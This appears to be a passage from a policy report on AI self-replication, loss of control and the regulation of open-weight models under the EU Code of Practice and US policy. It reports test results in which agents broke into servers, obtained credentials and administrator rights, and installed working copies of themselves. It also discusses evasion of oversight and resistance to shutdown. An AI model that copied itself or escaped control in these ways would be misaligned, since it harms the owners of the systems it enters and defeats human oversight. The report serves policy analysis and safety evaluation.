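Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their own rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it releases a model. Models' measured ability to self-replicate was rising throughout this period, so a lack of progress cannot explain the changes.

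### Endnote 7 in late 2026

NTIA's first premise, that agents were too weak, was consistent with the evidence published by July 2024, but may not have been true of the models then available. Pan and colleagues later found that models released as early as June 2024 could self-replicate on a prepared machine. An open-weight model that could do this may therefore already have been in circulation when NTIA published its report, though nobody had yet run the test.

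It is no longer true in general that AI agents cannot replicate themselves. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40 per cent of the time. In tests in 2026, open-weight models broke into servers and installed themselves there. However, no published test has shown an agent that finds its own targets, gets past real defences, pays for what it cannot steal and survives attempts to remove it.

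The second premise, that people gave AI too few permissions and resources, has weakened too. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data. Air and colleagues ran their open models in freely available coding tools and turned off the usual approval step for each command. Anthropic gave its test models internet access without knowing it.

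NTIA also assumed that people grant an agent its permissions. In the 2026 break-in tests, the agents found login details and gained administrator rights on machines whose owners, in the scenario, had given them no permissions. The permissions of an agent that can do this depend partly on its own ability and on how well strangers protect their computers, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights controls neither.

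## The EU Code of Practice and its critics

The AI Act's preamble names self-replication as a systemic risk but does not specify how to test for it or what level would be unacceptable. The European Commission addressed such details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it (signatories) follow its procedures to show that they comply with the Act, but companies may also show compliance in other ways.

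Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, who had defended SB 1047 the year before, chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and the AI researcher Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and gave self-replication more prominence over time.

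### How self-replication entered the definition

| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Name used for loss of control | Where self-replication appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Loss of control | In a list of dangerous capabilities |
| December 2024 | Five | Loss of human oversight | In a list of capabilities |
| March 2025 | Four | Loss of control | In the definition of the risk, and in a list of capabilities |
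| July 2025 (final) | Four | Loss of control | In the definition of the risk, and in a list of capabilities |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included loss of control in its list of systemic risks, with a single line about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. It listed self-replication separately, among capabilities that might cause systemic risks, alongside self-improvement and the ability to train other models. This grouping is close to the one in recital 110 of the AI Act.

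The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December, renamed the risk and merged it with another, the use of AI to automate AI research. The description of the merged risk mentioned deception and the evasion of oversight but not self-replication, which stayed in the list of capabilities. The drafters also removed the word "dangerous" from that list's heading, explaining that a capability is not a risk in itself. Signatories would have had to consider self-replication as one of many items when analysing a risk.

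The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added self-replication to the definition of loss of control. The drafters restored the name "loss of control" because people had told them it was clearer. They also added a sentence saying that control might be lost through a model's unintended tendencies, technical failures, "intentional modifications" or attempts to bypass safeguards. For open-weight models, this was the most useful sentence in any of the drafts, because it covered people deliberately launching a self-replicating model as well as models escaping unprompted.

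The final text of the Code no longer refers to deliberate modification of a model by people as a possible origin of loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that text with a statement from the chairs, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication as one of several possible origins, along with misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals and power-seeking. A signatory should still consider deliberate modification, because other clauses cover the removal of safeguards.

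The drafters also never defined self-replication. The final glossary has an entry for the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights but none for replication, and the chapter does not distinguish between making one working copy and replicating autonomously over time. One company could therefore test whether its model can install itself on a prepared machine, another could test whether copies survive attempts to remove them, and both could report testing for self-replication.

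### What a signatory must do

Loss of control is one of four "specified" risks in the Code's final text. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A signatory has to put all four through the full risk assessment process, even if it considers one very unlikely. For other risks, it first decides whether its model poses them.

The process begins with scenarios describing how the harm could occur. In March the drafters wanted at least one scenario for each risk that accounted for foreseeable misuse, whether "negligent, reckless, or wilful". Under the final text, companies need only provide an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. For an open-weight model, a careful company might describe a criminal who launches a replicating agent and a small firm that forgets about one.

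The final text's most demanding requirements concern evaluations. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, which can mean fine-tuning the model and giving it better supporting software. They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 working days to test for most risks. These rules respond to the worry, raised by MIRI and by Pan and colleagues, that weak testing understates what a model can do.

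Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already considered safe or they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, using either numbers or words such as "moderate". For self-replication, words may be the only honest option, since no published test measures how long a population of copies would survive on the open internet.

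The estimate feeds into the decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and here the company sets its own standard. For each specified risk it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. The March draft had an example for loss of control, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data, but it did not concern replication. A company might define three tiers of its own:

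- the model installs a working copy of itself on a machine prepared for the purpose;
- it breaks into a weakly defended server and installs a copy there;
- its copies make further copies faster than people remove them.

The company could accept the first two and refuse the third. The Code does not forbid this, but the company has to justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

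The developer must also add a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that users might get round. Suppose it decides not to release a model that succeeds in more than 10 per cent of break-in tests, and its new model succeeds in 4 runs out of 50, or 8 per cent. Because the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent with so few runs, and users may write better supporting software than the testers did, a sensible margin would rule out releasing the model.

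A signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The Code therefore goes further than NTIA's report or SB 53, because it can make self-replication a reason to withhold weights. However, this applies only when a model crosses a threshold set by its own developer.

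Officials may learn the result too late to act on it. A signatory must confirm its general risk framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five working days. The report on the particular model is due only by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Officials who disagree with a report on a closed model can still ask the company to restrict access, but thousands of people could download an open-weight model in those three weeks.

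### The clauses on open weights

The final text adjusts particular duties for open-weight models rather than creating a separate regime for them. Most of the adjustments reflect the fact that a developer cannot guard or monitor a model after releasing its weights.

| Subject | Rule in the final text | Consequence for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Signatories consider how they release a model and how easily users can remove its safeguards | Open release counts as a possible source of risk |
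| Safeguards | They must suit the release strategy and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning | Refusal training alone is unlikely to be enough |
| Staged access | Keeping the weights private at first is one suggested safeguard | Delay is an option, not a duty |
| Monitoring | Suggested methods include searching code repositories, known malware and public forums | The developer can look for signs of replication without usage logs |
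| Access for outside researchers | Publishing the weights is one accepted way of providing it | Openness helps to meet a duty |
| Security | The duty to protect the weights ends when the developer publishes them | The developer no longer guards against copying |
| Weaker models | A model is exempt from the security duties if some downloadable model is more capable | One company's open release can relax another's security |

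The last rule matters most for closed models. It makes sense as a rule about theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the security duties also include isolating a model so that it cannot copy itself out. The drafters did not specify whether an exempt model has to be inferior in every respect or only overall. A developer could therefore claim the exemption for a closed model that is slightly worse than the best open one at most tasks but better at breaking into servers.

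Incident reporting also changes once the weights are public. The Code's glossary limits exfiltration to transfers from "secure storage", which leaves out an open model that copies itself between strangers' computers. However, signatories promise to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. That rule could cover an open model that broke into servers to copy itself.

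### Whether an open model could pass

An open-weight model that cannot replicate itself, even after skilled people have fine-tuned it to do so, would easily pass under the Code. If a model has some ability to replicate, its developer needs another argument. Ordinary safeguards help little, because the Code's final text treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

Removing material from the training data lasts longer, but it is more practical against biological weapons than against self-replication. A developer can leave out research on dangerous viruses and lose few customers. But to copy itself, a model needs skills that many customers want from an agent, such as moving files, installing software and fixing errors on a remote server.

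Size is a more promising argument, because a very large model needs expensive hardware and its copies would have few machines to run on. But the developer would have to allow for compression and for hardware that improves after release. Signatories must ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before they proceed. An open-weight developer has to forecast those risks correctly at release, because it cannot change the safeguards or withdraw the model later, as the company behind a closed model can.

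The Code also includes a form of marginal risk, since the developer could compare its model with others. Signatories may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a reference model on both general benchmarks and benchmarks for the risk in question, and if there is no materially different scenario for harm or other known difference that would materially raise the risk. Such a model does not need outside evaluation for that risk. A model that was on the market before July 2025 may serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

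This would help a developer that replaces one open model with another of about the same ability. The developer would find it much harder to justify an open release by pointing to a closed model, because the comparison covers safeguards as well as abilities, and publishing the weights removes the safeguards that run on the company's servers.

An open model that can replicate under laboratory conditions could therefore pass under the Code, mainly because its developer had set the limit above laboratory replication. Such a limit is justifiable while the tests use undefended machines, but it will be harder to justify if models start to succeed against real defences.

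Some of the most relevant models may never face the test. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that did best in the break-in tests by Air and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, it would take more than 60 trillion tokens of training data to bring a model of that size to the Act's threshold:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10^10) ≈ 6.2 × 10^13 tokens

The chapter would apply to a model only if its developer used enough computation, of the kinds that count, to reach the compute threshold, or if the Commission designated the model individually. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to keep the number that low by raising the threshold or by considering what models can do.

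### The charge that loss of control is speculative

Of the four specified risks, loss of control best fits Carey's description of systemic risks as speculative, because nobody has yet seen a model escape human control and keep itself running. Zoe Lofgren and the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised similar objections in the American debates. If these critics are right, the Code makes companies spend time and money on a danger that may never arise, and makes open release look riskier than the evidence shows.

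The drafters relied partly on the precautionary principle, the idea in EU law that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify inaction. In the final text, they applied it to risks that no one can yet fully assess with the available data. The principle explains why they did not wait for proof of harm, but it could also justify including almost any imaginable danger.

The December draft had given more specific reasons, favouring risks that major international frameworks recognised, that developers could assess, and that some companies or scientists had already shown how to assess in part. The March draft dropped these considerations on the grounds that they might change and could depend on a signatory's circumstances.

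International recognition is a weak reason to include self-replication. The December draft gave the G7's code of conduct as its first example of a suitable framework, and the phrase about self-replication in recital 110 comes from that same code. Repeating the phrase made the risk look better established but added no evidence.

A much better argument for requiring companies to evaluate self-replication is that it can be measured. The Fudan group and the UK AI Security Institute had both built tests of self-replication or its component skills before the Code's final text appeared. A month of testing is also a small burden for a company that has spent tens of millions of euros on training. So the requirement is reasonable even to someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely.

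The critics' argument is stronger when applied to the next stage, estimating harm. A test can show how often a model copies itself, but the Code also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of the resulting harm, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate either. Two competent companies could reach opposite conclusions about release from the same results. The drafters partly acknowledged this problem by allowing estimates in words. The uncertainty justifies modesty about the estimate more than it justifies skipping the test.

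### Fundamental rights

Other critics thought the drafters had chosen the wrong risks. Large-scale illegal discrimination was one of the six risks listed in the November draft and one of the five in the December draft. The December draft also added a second list of risks for additional consideration, including privacy and illegal content. Critics said this ranked risks in a way the Act did not and made serious harms to rights look optional.

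In March the drafters also moved discrimination to the second list. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that making it voluntary to address such risks amounted to rewriting what legislators had agreed. Recital 110 gives this complaint some support. It names bias and discrimination as well as self-replication, so the drafters could not have chosen between them based on the recital alone.

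The chairs replied that they had kept the risks most specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. They called some of the dropped risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the Act's rules on AI systems and EU law on data protection and online platforms. They have a fair point about discrimination, which a simple program for sorting job applications can cause just as a frontier model can.

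The same test, applied consistently, is a problem for self-replication. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, even a model small enough to run on a personal computer sometimes copied itself. If the ability is no longer specific to the most advanced models, a critic could argue that self-replication fails the test, as discrimination did. The best answer is that copying is only one part of loss of control. Getting past real defences and surviving attempts at removal probably still require abilities near the frontier.

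Loss of control also probably did not displace discrimination from the list. It was on every version, and the list grew shorter with each draft until March. The final text restored some attention to rights. It added serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights to the capabilities that signatories consider, and it requires them to look for risks to rights when they compile their own lists. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes this broader search alongside the four risks that need particular attention. The Code still treats the two risks differently. A company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and stop there, but it has to define tiers for loss of control.

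### The burden on open release

The objection that the Code burdens open developers was strongest against the December draft. A company that released a model only as open source would have had to enforce licence terms requiring users to test the model in their own systems, to the company's own standard of rigour. Developers with no other information about how their models were used would have needed licences requiring users to share evidence of systemic risks. Neither duty would have worked with people who download a model anonymously, and both fit badly with the idea of open source. The drafters removed both duties before the final text.

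Some of the drafts' concessions to open developers were harder to justify. The December draft proposed that large companies aim to spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety work, which looks for dangers nobody has thought of yet. For companies that only published open-source models, the target was zero. This would have excused those companies from looking for unforeseen dangers in models they could never withdraw after release. The March draft dropped numerical targets altogether.

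In March the drafters also removed a duty to monitor retired models. They said this seemed hard to do, "especially for open-weights models", and was not the best use of resources. Both points are probably true, but a replicating model would not stop when its developer withdrew it from download, and old open models can stay in use for years.

The Code imposes heavy duties on developers of open and closed models alike, such as evaluations, outside testing and regular reports. Open-weight developers face an extra difficulty because they must show in advance that a model is acceptable without safeguards they can update. This difficulty comes more from the nature of open release than from the Code's rules. The drafters could have lightened the burden by letting developers test only the version they publish, with its refusals intact, but such a test would reveal little about what people could do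 with the weights.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended the approach when the March draft appeared. Marcus compared general models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every car that uses one. The comparison supports placing the main duties on the original developer, who knows the model best. It works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can modify them and distribute copies.

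### Companies as their own judges

The Code is also open to the opposite criticism, that it lets companies assess their own work. A signatory defines its tiers, chooses its outside evaluators, estimates the risk and decides whether the result is acceptable. The drafters made self-assessment easier over time. In December they wanted companies to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, but in March they removed this because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways.

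A common scale would have been especially useful for self-replication. If one developer treats a successful break-in as unacceptable and another accepts it, the first developer's caution achieves little once the second has published its weights. The public may also be unable to compare the developers' standards. The December draft provided for publishing redacted versions of companies' frameworks and model reports. Under the final text, companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

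The chairs argued for this flexibility in December, saying that a fixed set of safeguards could become outdated or even counterproductive and that companies should instead be responsible for achieving the right outcome. They also had no agreed threshold for self-replication to adopt. A limit based on the 2024 tests of whether a model could copy itself to a prepared machine might by now have stopped the release of many ordinary coding models without much evidence that they were dangerous.

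A company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for its conclusions, the results of all relevant evaluations and samples of the model's behaviour in them. It must also describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The drafters said in March that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could reject a company's conclusion. This is a better check than SB 53 provides, but it depends on officials who can understand the evidence and respond in time.

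The chairs themselves doubted that the Commission was ready. In their closing statement, published with the chapter by the Future of Life Institute, they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also wanted a team to follow frontier AI developments, because constant deadlines had left no one responsible for doing so. When enforcement began a year later, the evaluation unit still had far fewer than 100 staff.

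### Who signed, and what has happened since

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral's signature is some evidence that a leading publisher of open weights could accept the duties, but the evidence is limited because Mistral also keeps some models closed and signatories set their own limits.

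Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe. He objected to overreach in general and did not single out loss of control or self-replication. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers self-replication. It supported that chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other requirements would harm innovation.

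No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including Qwen. The Act still applies to systemic-risk models that they place on the EU market. But companies that have not signed have not promised to define risk tiers for loss of control or to hold back a model that reaches one. The Commission would have to use the Act itself to get the same result.

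The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026 but appears to have taken no further enforcement action, and no decision restricting an open-weight model has been reported. The chairs had recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Two years is three to six times as long as the lag between leading closed and open models that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025.

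## American federal policy since the NTIA report

In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted and monitor them for danger. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal policy continued to leave them unrestricted and dropped most of the monitoring. But in 2026 officials began to discuss restrictions because the strongest open-weight models now came from China, though self-replication hardly came up in that discussion.

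### The end of the monitoring scheme

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the NTIA report. NTIA had already delivered the report, so he did not need to withdraw its advice. The revocation ended the requirement that developers of dual-use foundation models give the government the results of any safety tests for self-replication. The requirement did not oblige anyone to run such tests, but it could have given officials results that companies had chosen not to publish.

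No federal agency appears to have set an indicator or threshold for self-replication, either before the revocation or in the almost two years since. Agencies had little time to set one before the revocation, since NTIA's report came out less than six months before the inauguration.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open ones. The department reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks, a wording that, like NTIA's "as-yet", left room to change the policy later.

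Under the exemption for weaker closed models, the United States would have stopped controlling an American closed model once a Chinese company published a stronger open one. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### Open weights as an American asset

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration argued that open-weight models could become the standard for business and research around the world and therefore had geostrategic value. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights and promised them a supportive environment, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models for danger, the new task of bringing companies and others together to get more small businesses using open models.

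This was consistent with the 2024 report, but the administration did not say what evidence would lead it to reconsider. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes governments from Brussels to Beijing for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed.

The plan named cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as possible dangers of the most powerful models, and it put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of evaluating them. CAISI, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had been called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it the month before. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The plan also called for research into controlling AI systems, mainly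 so that the armed forces and others could rely on them. It did not mention self-replication or loss of control.

Whether self-replication counts as a demonstrable risk depends on whether the standard is demonstrated capability or demonstrated harm. There is a strong case that it meets the first standard. Nobody has shown that it causes serious harm outside a laboratory, but the same was true of AI-designed biological weapons, which were on Lutnick's list.

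### What CAISI tested

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models come closest to the monitoring that NTIA had in mind. They compare each model with earlier American ones, which gives an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, and so of how long policymakers have to prepare before open models match the capabilities of current closed ones.

| Model | Developer | Assessment | What the testers examined | Main comparison |
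|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | May 2026 | Hacking, coding, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | July 2026 | General ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Hacking | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

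The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), and Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) lists the subjects tested. The figures for GLM-5.2, which was released in June, follow from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment matched it with an OpenAI model from December for general ability and an Anthropic model from February for hacking.

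The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached similar results, estimating the lag at four to seven months, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. UK AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed systems to act before others get the same hacking ability without the same safeguards. This is the same idea as NTIA's runway. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

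None of these assessments lists a test of self-replication. The closest is an attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An agent starts with a foothold on the network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

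An agent that can take over a network can do the hardest part of what Air and colleagues tested in their break-in experiments. The testers could have turned the exercise into a test of self-replication by putting a suitable processor in one of the machines and adding a 33rd step, in which the agent installs a working copy of a model there. This would have been a small addition compared with building the network.

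CAISI's staff also did by hand much of what a replicating agent would have to do. To test GLM-5.2, they downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, set the model up on cloud servers with data-centre processors, and checked that it worked properly. They did not report asking GLM-5.2 to do the same for itself. In simplified tests by Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic, GLM-5.2 succeeded at something similar. The government had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but the official assessment contained no indication of this ability.

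Another limitation is that CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although it acknowledged that users can remove them. The refusals probably had little effect on the hacking scores, since the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. They could matter a lot in a test of self-replication, because some models in the tests by Air and colleagues often refused to copy themselves, and a criminal would use a version that did not refuse.

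CAISI had reasons to keep its tests narrow. Its mandate emphasised hacking and weapons, and it worked fast, publishing the GLM-5.2 assessment about three weeks after the model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights. Two governments had tested a Chinese model before its weights were public, as NTIA had wanted. But neither had settled which test results would lead it to ask Moonshot AI to wait.

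### One row of NTIA's scheme, filled in

NTIA wanted every risk to have an indicator, a threshold and responses. The row below illustrates what these could be for self-replication, but no agency has proposed them.

| Indicator | Threshold | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent, told to copy itself but given no login details, breaks into a weakly defended server and leaves a working copy of a model there | Success in 20 per cent of at least 30 attempts | If a closed model reaches the threshold: test new open models before release, warn hosting companies, prepare identity checks for people who rent processors. If an open model reaches it: bring in those checks and consider limiting new releases to hosted versions |

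Air and colleagues measured almost exactly this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored just under 20 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 easily passed that threshold in February 2026. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had passed it by May. If officials had run the same test on each model at its release, they would have had about three months to prepare. A 10 per cent threshold would have triggered preparations in November, with Claude Opus 4.5, and given officials up to six months.

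Officials who relied on published research would have had no time to prepare, because Air and colleagues published their results for closed and open models together. Officials will have time to prepare only if someone with access to new closed models is already testing them for self-replication. CAISI is well placed to do this, but it would have to include self-replication in its tests.

The published results would therefore have triggered action under this row, but it is less clear which actions they would have justified. Warning hosting companies and testing more models take few resources and make sense even if the danger turns out to be small. Limiting new releases is harder to defend on this evidence, since the servers in the tests had almost no defences and NTIA had set a high bar for intervention.

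A stricter row might set the threshold at copies that multiply faster than people can remove them from defended machines. No published result comes near that, so officials using this threshold would have done nothing. The stricter threshold is closer to real harm, but if an open model were the first to reach it, anyone could already have downloaded the weights. It would make more sense to start preparing at the lower threshold and impose restrictions at the higher one than to use one threshold for both.

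The open model that crossed the threshold came from a Chinese company, a problem NTIA had less reason to worry about in 2024, when American open models led the field. Washington could tell Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Qwen, but it could not order Alibaba to stop publishing it elsewhere. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China's support for open weights exploits the absence of any American legal tools for regulating weights once they are public.

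### Export controls in June, ban proposals in July

The federal government's most drastic step in 2026 concerned closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Lawfare reports that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The government imposed the controls because of the models' hacking ability, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, and later removed them.

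Anthropic could comply with the order because it ran the models itself. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and advertised it as a model that borders could not cut off. That availability reassured customers, but it would also have prevented Z.ai from complying with a similar order.

In July, attention turned to Chinese open models. Moonshot AI had just launched Kimi K3, and Axios reported on 20 July that officials were looking at ways to keep American companies from using Chinese AI. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, limits on government purchasing, and warnings from cybersecurity agencies. It attributes the renewed concern to China's growing influence as its cheap models caught up with American ones. A commentary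 in Tech Policy Press says the motive was retaliation, as American companies had accused Chinese developers of adversarial distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission.

The reported reasons were competition, the alleged theft of capabilities, and cybersecurity. Neither account mentions a model escaping control. A ban on business use would also have done little to prevent most forms of self-replication, because a criminal launching a replicating agent would ignore it. The ban might have reduced the risk of drift a little, since fewer firms would have run modified models and forgotten about them. But firms could have switched to American open models, which can drift just as easily.

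The Entity List has another weakness. ChinaTechNews describes a listing as a way to block American access to a company's technology, but Z.ai was already on the list when CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing the model's weights or the US government from obtaining them.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Nvidia organised the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after its publication. The signatories argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

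They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then discussed only one danger, cyberattacks, and argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. They did not mention self-replication or loss of control in the wider sense.

Their argument about defenders applies to self-replication up to a point. The Fudan group and Guan and colleagues based their findings about replicating agents on experiments with open models, and a security team could use the same models to practise finding and removing copies. But removing copies also depends on tracing them, which the signatories had just conceded is difficult. They also wanted protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which for a model that copies itself would mean waiting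 until it had already spread.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban (Amodei 2026). His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it published the weights. His second was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models "may have serious alignment problems". He thought open models could increase this second risk, because developers can hardly monitor or safeguard them and cannot withdraw them.

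Amodei did not mention self-replication, although researchers at his company have warned about it. He came closer to the subject than the letter's signatories had, because he raised alignment problems, which could cause a model to escape unprompted.

His case against a ban is also incomplete. He argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is convincing about criminals, but a law-abiding business can run a misaligned model without knowing it. His preferred remedy, mandatory testing, covers that case better. He wanted any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he recognised that the tests would be effective only if China took part. Whether they would detect self-replication risk depends on what testers include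 under alignment, since a model that always follows instructions can still copy itself when a criminal tells it to.

Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones, so it would gain if testing slowed its open competitors, although Amodei denied that this was his aim. The commentary in Tech Policy Press supports Amodei's basic position without sharing his commercial interest. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says this is no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

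Other contributions that summer had less to do with self-replication. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could lead to the state providing AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post about the letter, weighs users' ability to own their AI outright against its usefulness to criminals.

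### Controls in Washington and Beijing

Khawam's analysis, published in Lawfare on 29 September, starts from the premise that developers lose control over who holds their model weights once they publish them. This is different from humans losing control over what an AI system does. He concludes that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. US export rules generally exclude technology that its owner has made freely available to the public, so a control on the weights themselves has to take effect before release.

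After a model's weights are released, the most useful way to limit self-replication is probably to control the supply of data-centre processors, which few companies make or rent out. This control would be less effective if small models became able to spread across household devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

The Chinese government is better placed than the American government to stop the release of Chinese weights, and it has begun to consider doing so. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly even by barring public release. Cheung and Wang expected a tiered system, in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

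On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not giving foreigners access through an API. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to such a model on its own servers but might not be able to publish it. NTIA had listed the same arrangement among its possible restrictions. China's stated concerns were national security and its rivalry with the United States.

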